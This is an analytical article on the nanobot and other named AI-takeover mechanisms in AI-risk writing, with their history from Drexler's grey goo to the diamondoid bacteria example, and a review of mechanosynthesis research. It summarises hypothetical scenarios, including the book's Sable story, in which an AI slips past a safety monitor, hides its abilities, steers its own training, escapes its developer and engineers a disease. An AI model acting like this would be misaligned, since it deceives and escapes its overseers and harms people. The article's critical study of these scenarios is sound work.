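# Nanobots and other named takeover mechanisms in popular explanations of AI risk

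## What is a named takeover mechanism meant to show?

In writing about AI risk, a takeover mechanism is the specific means, physical or social, by which an AI wins control of the world. Some researchers and writers think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at planning, science, persuasion and other intellectual work, could take control irreversibly and might well kill everyone in the process. People new to this idea tend to ask how. The best-known answer is "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of a very stiff material that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave that answer in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The idea is older, but most later argument goes back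 to that passage.

*On thinking about AI risks concretely*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several mechanisms named by other writers. The scenario *AI 2027* describes biological weapons followed by drones, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* describes an engineered organism together with conventional war, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes a slower end in which people lose what they need to survive. One commenter on the essay thinks that a superintelligence might instead leave humans alive but permanently powerless.

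### The argument around the example

The mechanism is one part of a longer argument, and it comes late. In outline:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It is misaligned, which is to say that its goals differ from what its makers intended.
3. Given those goals, it gains something by removing human interference.
4. It is able to do so.

Step 3 does not require malice. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". People could also threaten whatever the AI is doing by switching it off or building a rival.

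Nanobots bear only on step 4. Showing that self-copying machines are possible or impossible would not tell us whether AI training produces misaligned goals, and it would leave the case for steps 1 to 3 unchanged. A reviewer in Lawfare made similar distinctions when discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The reviewer thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives. Only the second question has much to do with mechanisms.

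Step 4 contains two separate claims, that the AI can defeat humanity and that it can carry on afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group, made this distinction in objecting to Yudkowsky's picture of a world where "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, it would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and factories that keep its hardware going. A mechanism that only kills people therefore supports just the first claim, and the AI would still need a way to power, repair and replace its machines.

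### Item 2 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill us. The famous passage, item 2, opens with a general claim that does not mention nanobots. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough mind with a "channel of causal influence" of even medium bandwidth can "bootstrap" without much trouble to overwhelming powers that are "independent of human infrastructure".

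In that sentence, a channel of causal influence is any connection through which the AI's outputs change things outside it, such as an internet link. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky suggests that text read by humans would probably be enough for something much smarter than us. To bootstrap is to use modest tools to make better ones, then use those to make still better ones. "Independent of human infrastructure" means that the AI no longer needs us at the end of the process, which is the requirement AI Impacts had in mind. Yudkowsky made the same point more plainly in a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless. He argued that a technology doesn't exist until somebody thinks of it, that humans are not the best possible minds for thinking of it, and that the internet already reaches enough people and devices for a faster and better mind to build what we have not.

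Only then comes the example, which he calls his "lower-bound model" of how such a mind would kill everyone. Its stages are these:

1. The AI gets access to the internet.
2. It orders custom-made biological molecules from commercial firms.
3. It bribes or persuades a person, who has no idea that the client is an AI, to combine what arrives.
4. The mixture forms a crude first nanofactory.
5. That factory builds better machinery, which builds the diamondoid bacteria. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air.
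6. The machines spread through the atmosphere and hide in human bodies.
7. They strike together, on a timer.

Getting online, placing an order and hiring a helper need no new technology. Nearly all the technical difficulty is in the middle steps, where a mixture becomes a factory and the factory makes something far better than itself. Yudkowsky mentions an old objection, that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold, and remarks that he hears it less since AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. That is a fair reply to the objection, but it is little evidence that folded proteins could build a working factory of a quite different kind.

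The example also doesn't closely match the claim. The claim covers any medium-bandwidth channel, but the example uses the internet and a cooperative human. The claim is that takeover will not be difficult, but the example, if every stage works, shows only that it is possible. The example also stops at the deaths, so a reader has to infer that machinery capable of making the weapon could also make power plants and computers. Yudkowsky and Soares make that inference explicit in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, where they describe similar self-copying machines grouping together to build larger structures, including power plants.

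Conversely, the general claim could be true even if nanotechnology does not work at all. Item 3 of the essay lists routes that don't need it. For example, an AI could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate people as if they were machinery.

Several later items in the essay also use "build nanotechnology" as an example of a task so hard that any AI able to do it is already dangerous, and so expensive to attempt that nobody could train the AI on a million failures. Removing the diamondoid bacteria from item 2 would not affect this use, but if advanced nanotechnology were shown to be impossible, Yudkowsky would need another example.

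### Forecast, lower bound or illustration

How much a critic achieves by refuting the nanobot scenario depends on what kind of claim it was, and people often argue about it with different kinds in mind.

Read as a forecast, the passage fails if any stage is impossible or if there is good reason to think the AI would prefer a different route. Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend their scenarios as forecasts. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction", because combining a handful of individually plausible choices makes any one path very unlikely. They also say that nothing guarantees nanotechnology would be a superintelligence's first move.

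Those disclaimers cover less than they seem to. In the same discussion of nanotechnology, the two men write that the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it finds "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech", after which humanity loses. They are forecasting how powerful the technology will be, without specifying which technology. Even though nobody predicted bacteria specifically, the forecast would be wrong if no technology that decisive were within reach of an early superintelligence.

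The example can be read as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do: this plan would work, and a better mind would find one at least as good. Yudkowsky's wording in 2022 supports this reading. He explained that he picked nanotechnology because others had analysed what looked like physically attainable minimum capabilities, and he thought those minimums "sufficient to carry the point". The lower bound holds only if the plan would work, so chemistry matters most on this reading. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique by the pseudonymous writer titotal, accordingly describes the passage as a "lower bound" scenario and turns to the experimental research.

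A named mechanism may be meant to show the minimum that physics allows, or the minimum that an early superintelligence could do with the equipment it could get before anyone stopped it. On the physics, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. They also cite *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler used deliberately cautious calculations to argue that machines could go well beyond biology. They concede that an AI might not be able to build everything physics allows. Their "best guess" is that it could build such machines, because they think the engineering is mostly a matter of thinking and expect testing to be fairly short.

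For anyone who takes the example as a lower bound, the argument probably depends mainly on that guess. A stage that physics forbids, or one that needs long experiments that thought can't replace, would be evidence against it. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that thought alone can go a long way where we already have very accurate theories, but stalls where the answer depends on accidents of history that somebody has to observe, as with the workings of the human body. If he is right, hiding a tiny machine in several billion bloodstreams could need far more experiment than designing it.

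If the named mechanism would not work, it fails to establish a lower bound on the AI's abilities. Those abilities might still exceed the proposed bound, since losing a lower bound does not supply an upper one. But the speaker has then shown nothing with the example and must rely on the general claim again.

An example meant to set a lower bound can easily turn into a looser claim, as happens when Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a medical design. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out on paper an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times more oxygen per unit of volume than a natural one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design may well fail. They deny that this gives any reason to think no artificial cell could ever do hundreds of times better than ours, because engineering needs only one success and can tolerate a thousand failures. That is a sensible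 point about engineering, but it means Freitas's cell no longer serves as proof of what is possible. It only illustrates a belief about how much room for improvement exists, and that belief needs other support.

On the last reading, the example is an illustration. The speaker means that a much better planner will find some way to win, but that we cannot say which, much as a novice cannot name the moves a chess champion will use to beat him. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the story in their book this way. They write that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and that the general arguments earlier in the book "carry the case". By 2025 they were also treating nanotechnology somewhat more as an illustration. They called their guess about it not critical to the book's argument, because they held that humanity would lose even in a world where no single technology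 could bring immediate victory.

If a named mechanism is only an illustration, errors in its chemistry do little to weaken the argument. A stronger objection would be evidence that superior planning does not lead to control, either because the routes to takeover are few and humans could guard them, or because physical resources and human cooperation limit even a brilliant planner. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* makes this kind of objection by distinguishing capability from power. Its author suspects that the problem starts with a well-known definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which the author reads as combining the two. Anyone who starts from that definition has already assumed that a superintelligence can get its way. The author replies that in the physical world, a superintelligence would have to solve practical problems before it could kill everyone.

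Yudkowsky and Soares propose testing their view by writing an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories assume an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A good story that needed neither assumption would be some evidence against their view, although people would argue about what counts as unrealistic. Without such a test, treating named mechanisms as illustrations is open to the charge in the title of a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. If each refuted mechanism is replaced by an unnamed better one, no finding about mechanisms can count against the general claim. That claim then has to be tested directly, with evidence about how far intelligence converts into power.

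### "But how?" and "that's science fiction"

Speakers also have to choose between naming no mechanism, which leaves the audience asking how a program on a computer could hurt anybody, and naming one, which sounds to the audience like science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently expect both reactions, since *Resources for Chapter 6* lists, among the questions answered in the book, how an AI can threaten us when it is "stuck inside a computer" and, directly after that, whether they are imagining impossible sci-fi technology.

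*On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes the exchange as a loop. Someone asks "ok, but how exactly?" and hears that the how does not matter. Sometimes a person does offer a mechanism, such as nanobots, but anyone who gives reasons to doubt it is told they have missed the point, and the loop starts again. The complaint is reasonable when a speaker offers the example as a lower bound and then, once it is challenged, calls it an illustration. It has less force against someone who said from the start that the example was only an illustration.

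Making the example tamer does not obviously help. For their book, Yudkowsky and Soares chose a scenario that does not depend on molecular manufacturing, set it as near to the present as they could, and had their fictional AI, Sable, choose among several options. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still called the result "a specific sci-fi story", while noting the caveats. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic story can sound implausible, because the real future will be full of odd details that would look absurd in a story, as social media would have looked to someone in 1925 who had never listened to a radio.

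Nielsen gives two deeper reasons for the difficulty. The first is that if a human can describe a path to extinction in detail, that path does not need superhuman intelligence. A mechanism that an audience can follow is therefore a poor sample of what a superintelligence would come up with, and a mechanism beyond human understanding would look like magic. The second is that the most convincing argument would be a complete, working recipe, which it would be wrong to publish. Nielsen sympathised with an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things go wrong, but he still thought the vagueness worth preserving. One commenter on the LessWrong essay keeps quiet to avoid putting such ideas into circulation or into the training data of AI models.

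None of this is evidence that the danger is real. Nielsen agrees, and adds that the same obstacles would exist if the whole worry were "total baloney". A listener cannot treat the missing details as a sign of hidden knowledge or as proof that the claim is baseless.

Nielsen gets around the problem by leaving AI out at first. He asks whether the laws of physics allow a cheap, simple recipe for destroying the world, and only then whether a superintelligence could find it. People can consider the first question without imagining a godlike machine. When Nielsen tried such questions on people, their intuitions differed surprisingly widely, and the differences seemed to affect what they thought about AI.

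## Where did the nanobot example come from?

The nanobot example began as a warning about an accident. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build machines and materials by placing molecules precisely. Factories of this kind would be most useful if they could copy themselves, and Drexler warned about what might happen if a self-copying machine got loose. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) reprints the passage, in which artificial "plants" crowd out real ones, and tough artificial "bacteria" that can eat anything spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem. Drexler also worried about thinking machines in the same chapter, but the grey goo scenario didn't depend on them.

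### Grey goo

Robert Freitas, whose artificial blood cell came up earlier, made what he called a first effort to work out the danger in numbers. He imagined a replicator of about 70 million atoms that takes 100 seconds to build its own mass. If nothing else slowed it down, the time needed to turn the living world into replicators would be

t = τ × ln(M_final / M_start)

where τ is the copying time, M_start is the mass of the first machine, and M_final is the mass of machines that all the carbon in living things could supply. The ratio of the two masses is close to 10³³, but its natural logarithm is only about 76. A single machine would therefore finish in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

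That figure ignores practical limits. Replicators drifting on the wind from one release point would need about a month to cover the Earth. Existing designs also called for elements that are scarce in living things, and waiting for enough sulphur could slow the copying by a factor of up to 41. The replicators would also give off heat. To limit the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas put near the level that climate monitoring would detect immediately, they would have to take about 20 months. Working faster would cause more warming and make them easier to detect.

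Freitas concluded that vigilant authorities could detect every version he examined early enough to respond. He also thought goo was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine able to digest the whole living world would take long and deliberate effort. This is reassuring about careless laboratories, but less so if somebody might want to build such a machine. Later explanations of AI risk proposed an AI as that deliberate builder.

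One of Freitas's variants gets its material from the air. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a futurist mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) explained that a replicator made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could get all its material from atmospheric gases. He thought it "pretty questionable" that anyone could make one, since most nanotechnology designs of any size needed other elements too. Freitas's paper also mentions the jet streams, and small flyers that could clump together into larger ones to travel faster.

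All of these details reappear in the passage from *AGI Ruin*, and Yudkowsky had known about the paper for 22 years by then. In the same mailing-list thread, he quoted Finney's worry that goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone finished building a global defence. Robert Bradbury disagreed, replying that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots (Bradbury, 2000).

The replicators in Freitas's heat calculation eat the biosphere, which takes a huge mass of machines and produces a lot of heat. Those in Yudkowsky's 2022 version only have to get a small dose into each person, so they would probably need far less material and give off far less heat. Freitas's conclusion about early detection depends on the heat, so it doesn't apply to the 2022 version without a new calculation.

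By 2004 Drexler wanted people to stop worrying about "grey goo", or runaway self-replicating machines. The idea had already appeared in fiction, and University of Toronto Magazine gives the example of Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, with its swarms of tiny flying robots. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix on safe manufacturing. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the same paper, Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and that fears of them had long hampered rational debate. But his point was about manufacturing, and someone looking for a weapon might want replicators because they spread.

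### An AI that sends emails

Yudkowsky at first expected people to invent this technology soon. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that it would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky cited Drexler's rough estimate, as of 1995, that it would arrive in 2015.

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky described an AI that builds molecular nanotechnology. The AI works out how proteins fold, then emails orders and gets help from someone it has paid or deceived. Yudkowsky reused the steps from the emailed orders onward in *AGI Ruin*.

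Drexler proposed starting from proteins. In a 1981 paper quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he argued that designing proteins would open a path to machinery that could position reactive molecules with atomic precision. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions.

Changing the inventor from people to a superintelligence also changed what could count as evidence against the example. A forecast that people will have nanotechnology by 2010 has failed if they do not have it in 2011. If a superintelligence is expected to invent it, slow progress in human laboratories is much weaker evidence, and the question becomes how much faster than people a superintelligence could work. That may be a good reason to keep the example, but someone who accepted it in 1999 because of the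 expected date needed a different reason in 2008.

The steps in the 2008 chapter end once the AI has nanotechnology, and they include no attack. Yudkowsky was showing how quickly an AI with only an internet connection could get physical tools of its own. In a retelling from about 2013, he used the same route to argue that a superintelligence would not wait for us to buy things from it, because it could rearrange matter directly. He added that anything beyond molecular nanotechnology is overkill from a human point of view.

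The attack in the nanobot example comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. A box in the book presents Yudkowsky's steps as the "mail-ordered DNA scenario". The main text describes an AI that prepares in secret and then strikes. If its weapon copies itself, the AI can start with a microscopic stock. It lets the weapon spread around the world at a concentration too low to detect, and at a set time tiny factories everywhere start producing poison gas or insect-like robots. Bostrom doesn't explain how these factories work, and he says a superintelligence could probably think of more effective ways to kill.

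By 2014, nearly everything in Yudkowsky's later passage was already in print. He had himself described the route from email to nanotechnology, Freitas had described the machine that lives on air and sunlight, and Bostrom had described the hidden worldwide stock that acts at a set time. Yudkowsky's main addition seems to be putting the machines inside human bodies.

Some readers were already uneasy about using the example at all. In *For FAI*, an early LessWrong discussion of whether molecular nanotechnology was the best thing to lead with, a participant wrote that the step from smart computer to nanobots would have put them off almost immediately if they had met it first. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe for people.)

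### How it reached the public

Many people first encountered the example in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay that Tim Urban published in 2015 on his illustrated blog, Wait But Why. The essay drew heavily on Bostrom and turned the attack into a short story. A small company builds Turry, an AI whose task is to write notes in convincing human handwriting. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. About a month later everyone on Earth dies, and Turry then converts the planet into more notes.

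Urban then explains that during her hour online, Turry tricked people into carrying out parts of a plan, which included getting laboratories to make the ingredients for self-copying nanobots. The nanobots spread until they covered the Earth, and then each released a tiny amount of poison gas. The story combines Yudkowsky's route to nanobots with Bostrom's strike, and adds a character and a joke about handwriting. Urban mainly wants to explain why an AI without malice would kill us, so he writes a good deal about Turry's goal. He barely explains how a laboratory order becomes a working nanobot, which is the step chemists find hardest to believe.

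Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with podcast interviews, an article in *Time* and a TED talk. The *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, covers the mechanism in only a couple of sentences. He writes that laboratories will make proteins from emailed instructions, so an AI that starts out confined to the internet could build artificial life forms or go straight to molecular manufacturing. He doesn't mention diamond or bacteria, or describe how either route would kill anybody.

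In the TED talk he declined to predict the method, comparing the task to guessing a stronger chess player's moves. But when answering a question afterwards, he suggested that an AI might go past ordinary biology to "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", a phrase that drew criticism later that year.

The length of the answer affected which steps Yudkowsky named. In *Time*, he told general readers about the email and the laboratory, which are the easiest parts to check because such firms exist. *AGI Ruin*, which was read by specialists and enthusiasts, gives the full sequence, including the parts that nobody has ever built.

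### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Titotal, a computational physicist, searched for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and found no matches in Google Scholar. An ordinary web search found very few pages, all of them by Yudkowsky or quoting him directly or indirectly. The oldest was a tweet of 15 September 2021. Titotal guessed that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase as poetic licence, to make nanobots feel more real. He called it an unwise choice because it sounds like an established scientific term, so people who look it up and find nothing will assume he made the whole thing up.

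Some commenters replied that Yudkowsky had made up only the name. Other people had long ago proposed building nanorobots out of diamondoid materials, and had pointed to natural bacteria as evidence that tiny self-copying machines are possible. One commenter credited him with the detail about sunlight and the elements in air, then corrected this after someone else traced it to Freitas's paper.

The older texts support the commenters, and both words in "diamondoid bacteria" were already in use. Drexler called his artificial replicators "bacteria", in quotation marks, in 1986. "Diamondoid" was a standard term among nanotechnologists for the materials they wanted to use. *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, the abstract of a talk for a 1990s nanotechnology conference, favours such materials because they help a machine stay stable and predictable while heat shakes it. Freitas quotes Drexler's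 "bacteria" within a few paragraphs of discussing diamondoid nanomachines. Yudkowsky appears to have been the first to combine the words.

So titotal was right that the phrase was new, and the commenters were right that it described an older idea. Because the phrase was new, someone who searched for it in 2022 would not have found Drexler or Freitas, and would have had no easy way to learn that engineers had been arguing about such machines for decades.

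The word "diamondoid" in "diamondoid bacteria" is also ambiguous. Most chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Nanotechnology advocates use it for any very stiff, strongly bonded material, and titotal found it applied to sapphire, which contains no carbon, on one of their websites. A chemist and a nanotechnologist could therefore disagree about whether diamondoid machines are plausible while picturing different substances.

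In a comment on 8 November 2023, Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he had "mostly shifted" to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble a diamond lattice mechanically. He had evidently begun to shift before titotal's critique appeared in September, since he had used similar words after the TED talk that April.

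The new name drew an immediate objection from titotal, who pointed out that calling a hypothetical machine covalently bonded does not distinguish it from existing bacteria. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the most common kind of bond in organic chemistry, and every living bacterium is full of them.

Yudkowsky presumably had a real contrast in mind. The links in a protein chain are covalent, but the chain folds into its working shape, and largely weaker forces hold it there. A machine with strong bonds throughout might be much tougher. Titotal considered this reading and replied that weak bonds are often useful, because a machine that assembles things also has to let go of them. Whether strong bonds would be an advantage depends on how such machines could be built, but either way, the phrase "covalently bonded bacteria" doesn't express the contrast.

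The change of name also made the claim harder to check. The word "diamondoid" had at least led titotal to a research programme whose progress anybody could look up, whereas "covalently bonded" applies to the whole of organic chemistry. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could just say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". Titotal much preferred that phrase, though it is less memorable, because it would describe what Yudkowsky believes without borrowing a scientific term.

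### The Sable story

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which replaces the short example with a three-chapter story. In the story, an AI company called Galvanic has just trained a new model, Sable. AI in Context quotes many of the details in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes written to accompany a video retelling.

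Galvanic sets Sable to work on a batch of hard math problems. Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours and has over a trillion "thoughts", each a long list of numbers. If each were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. Galvanic has tested its safety measures on earlier models, but Sable's thinking drifts into something like a new language, and a safeguard that should have raised the alarm fails to do so. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. Instead, it solves a few easier problems and thinks in a way that will make the next day's training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

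From there Sable gets copies of itself running outside Galvanic's control. It breaks back into the company to replace Sable-mini, a smaller model Galvanic has trained to imitate it, with a version of its own choosing. It also makes narrow, obedient versions of itself, including one that specialises in biomedicine. An engineered disease then spreads around the world in several waves, causing cancers. The survivors turn to AI for treatments, and hand over more computing power and more of the world's work to machines. In the final chapter Sable becomes a superintelligence, builds molecular machines and takes the planet apart.

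Unlike the 2022 passage, this story puts mass death before nanotechnology. The disease weakens people and makes them depend on machines, but leaves enough of them alive to keep the power stations running until robots can take over. This answers AI Impacts' objection that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would doom itself. The molecular machines come after Sable has effectively won, so a reader who thinks they are impossible can reject much of the last chapter but still has to deal with the story of how people lost control.

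At several points the story lists things Sable could do and treats the choice between them as unimportant. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted to stress how many options Sable has, and that the plot "arbitrarily follows one route among many". This is meant to stop readers from fixing on a single plan and looking for a flaw in it. It probably works better on readers who already find the listed plans plausible, because the story works out only one of them in detail and gives the others a sentence or so each.

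Yudkowsky and Soares write that they told only one story because they lacked the time and space for more. They say ten or a hundred stories showing how many different paths end badly might have been more convincing. They think that some people find the danger much more real once they picture one particular path, and that a story can tie together the abstract arguments in the first part of the book.

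The supplement does sketch three other openings. AI might improve suddenly through a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data. Progress might stall for years, until people write it off as hype, and then resume with a new algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI might gradually work its way into the economy until AIs acting together could cut humans out. These openings differ in how the AI gets its abilities, not in what weapons it uses, so they do little to show that the AI would have several ways to win once it had those abilities.

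Other choices were meant to make the story believable to readers. According to the supplement's list of questions for Part II, Galvanic is fairly careful so that Sable faces a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because that is realistic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the middle of the story "especially slow and comprehensible" among the plausible scenarios. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the start of the first chapter to the last. They think real events can move that fast, and compare them to the morning in 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb, but they judged that a story at that speed would seem less plausible.

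They are more confident about the end of the story than about the middle. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the final chapter their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". Its technologies include artificial ribosomes, poison carried by drones the size of insects or smaller, machines that take hydrogen out of stars, and oceans that boil as they cool the AI's machinery. For the oceans, they refer readers to Freitas's 2000 paper, so the goo calculations are still part of the case after 25 years. They accept that every item on the list is speculative, but they predict that a superintelligence's technology would end up close to the limits of physics, and add that it doesn't really matter how close.

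80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, soon retold the story in a 40-minute video for its channel AI in Context. The changes are mostly to the AI, Sable. In the book, Sable has a human-like long-term memory, thinks in its own number-language and works as a single mind across all its processors. In the video, it thinks in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, which makes it more like a scaled-up version of current language models. AI in Context made some of these changes to save time, and others to show that more capable versions of existing systems might be enough to create a risky situation, without a major breakthrough in how AI works. The 80,000 Hours page for the video links to several critiques of the book.

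## Could such nanomachines be built?

Yudkowsky's 2022 example needs molecular machines early on and the Sable story needs them only at the end, but both assume that somebody could build them. Bacteria and algae show that tiny self-copying machines can exist. Critics doubt that anyone could build a different kind out of stiff, strongly bonded material, or could get from proteins to such machines in a few years.

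Most of the relevant research is on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pushing reactive molecules into position with a tool, rather than letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas as in ordinary chemistry. The tool holds a small group of atoms over a chosen spot, presses until the group bonds there, and pulls away. With enough repetitions and enough kinds of tool, the method might build very complex objects, including more tools.

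### Placing two carbon atoms

The simplest useful task is to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In 2003, Merkle and Freitas proposed a family of tool tips to do this in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. Each tip is a small diamond-like cage that holds the carbon pair through atoms of a heavier element, such as germanium, which should release the pair more easily than carbon would.

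A year later David Mann and three colleagues, including Merkle and Freitas, simulated a tip of this kind at work. Titotal goes through their results in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The energies are in electronvolts (eV), and breaking a strong chemical bond takes a few eV.

1. The tool comes down, and the carbon pair bonds to the diamond while still holding on to the tool. This lowers the energy by about 3 eV, so it happens readily.
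2. The tool pulls away. Leaving the pair behind takes about 5 eV, which the machine can supply by pulling.
3. The pull strains the bonds at both ends of the pair, and nothing tells the tool's end to break first. It takes less energy for the pair to come away with the tool, which puts everything back where it started.

Titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. In the simulations, the germanium tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. Mann and his colleagues thought one success in five was too few for manufacturing but enough for a proof of concept.

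A later paper, apparently *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, followed the atoms' motion in more detail, and according to titotal it claimed that the germanium tool left the pair behind every time. He found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but said he didn't know enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force. The result could still be right, because a pull adds energy and its path can affect which bond breaks. But closely related simulations by overlapping teams had put the success rate at 20% and at 100%, so neither figure was very reliable until somebody tried the reaction.

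The 2004 simulations also showed a problem with using many tools at once. If two loaded tips met, they would tend to fuse. A tip could also tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour, which would make it useless. A microscope with a single tip can avoid both problems, but a nanofactory would need huge numbers of tips working close together.

### Ten months with diamond

Merkle and Freitas led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to demonstrate these reactions, assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel and finally build a factory able to copy itself. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but they never got the funding they wanted. Almost everyone involved was a theorist. The only experimental team belonged to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, who joined after a long correspondence in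 which he had called even the basic reaction "practically near-impossible".

Moriarty's team started working with diamond in 2008 and gave up after about ten months with only a few poor images of the surface. He told titotal that much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip. A scanning probe microscope moves a very sharp tip across a surface, and the last few atoms of the tip determine how much detail it can pick up. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones.

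The team moved to silicon and did much better, making a tiny mechanical switch that a tip could operate. This was mechanosynthesis of a kind, but it didn't deposit any atoms. With diamond, the first obstacle had been seeing it at all, which the calculations about germanium tips had not predicted. Titotal thinks that theorists easily miss problems like this, and that people outside the specialty have almost no chance of predicting them.

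When titotal asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty replied that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from it. He said that in the 33 years since IBM researchers spelled out their company's initials in xenon atoms, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed in 2023 that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they ever came. He called the diamond research "fairly dead" but said a new technique might revive it.

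### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The carbon pair that won't let go of its tool is an example of a problem that Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had raised in general terms. He and Drexler argued about it in print in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter that is sympathetic to Drexler, summarises the exchange. (Many supporters of cryonics hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies.)

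Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the site, and a machine would have to control too many of them at once. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool could not reliably release a reactive fragment in the right place. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. His tools would hold a reactive group, and the geometry and restricted movement would favour one reaction over the others.

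Smalley accepted that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, control chemistry very precisely. But they work in water, and he doubted that anything similar could work without it. Drexler argued from calculations and Smalley from a chemist's experience of how reactions behave, and for about twenty years there was little direct experimental evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Carbon on silicon

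The research had continued inside a company. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Nanofactory Corporation was working on diamondoid nanotechnology by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Nanofactory became CBN Nano Technologies, which began reporting experiments in 2025. Titotal was right that published research had nearly stopped, but he could not have known about this work from the literature.

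The company in effect turned the microscope upside down. The moving part carries a broad, flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules stand on a second silicon surface beneath it. Each molecule is both a sharp tip for imaging the flat silicon and a tool for changing it. Because chemists make the molecules to a design, the researchers know what is on the end of each tip, which avoids some of the trouble Moriarty had. In August 2025, a team member's post on Somewhereville, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), announced an early version of these molecules. That December, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described using one to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon. Biostasis reports that this worked in 27 of 28 attempts.

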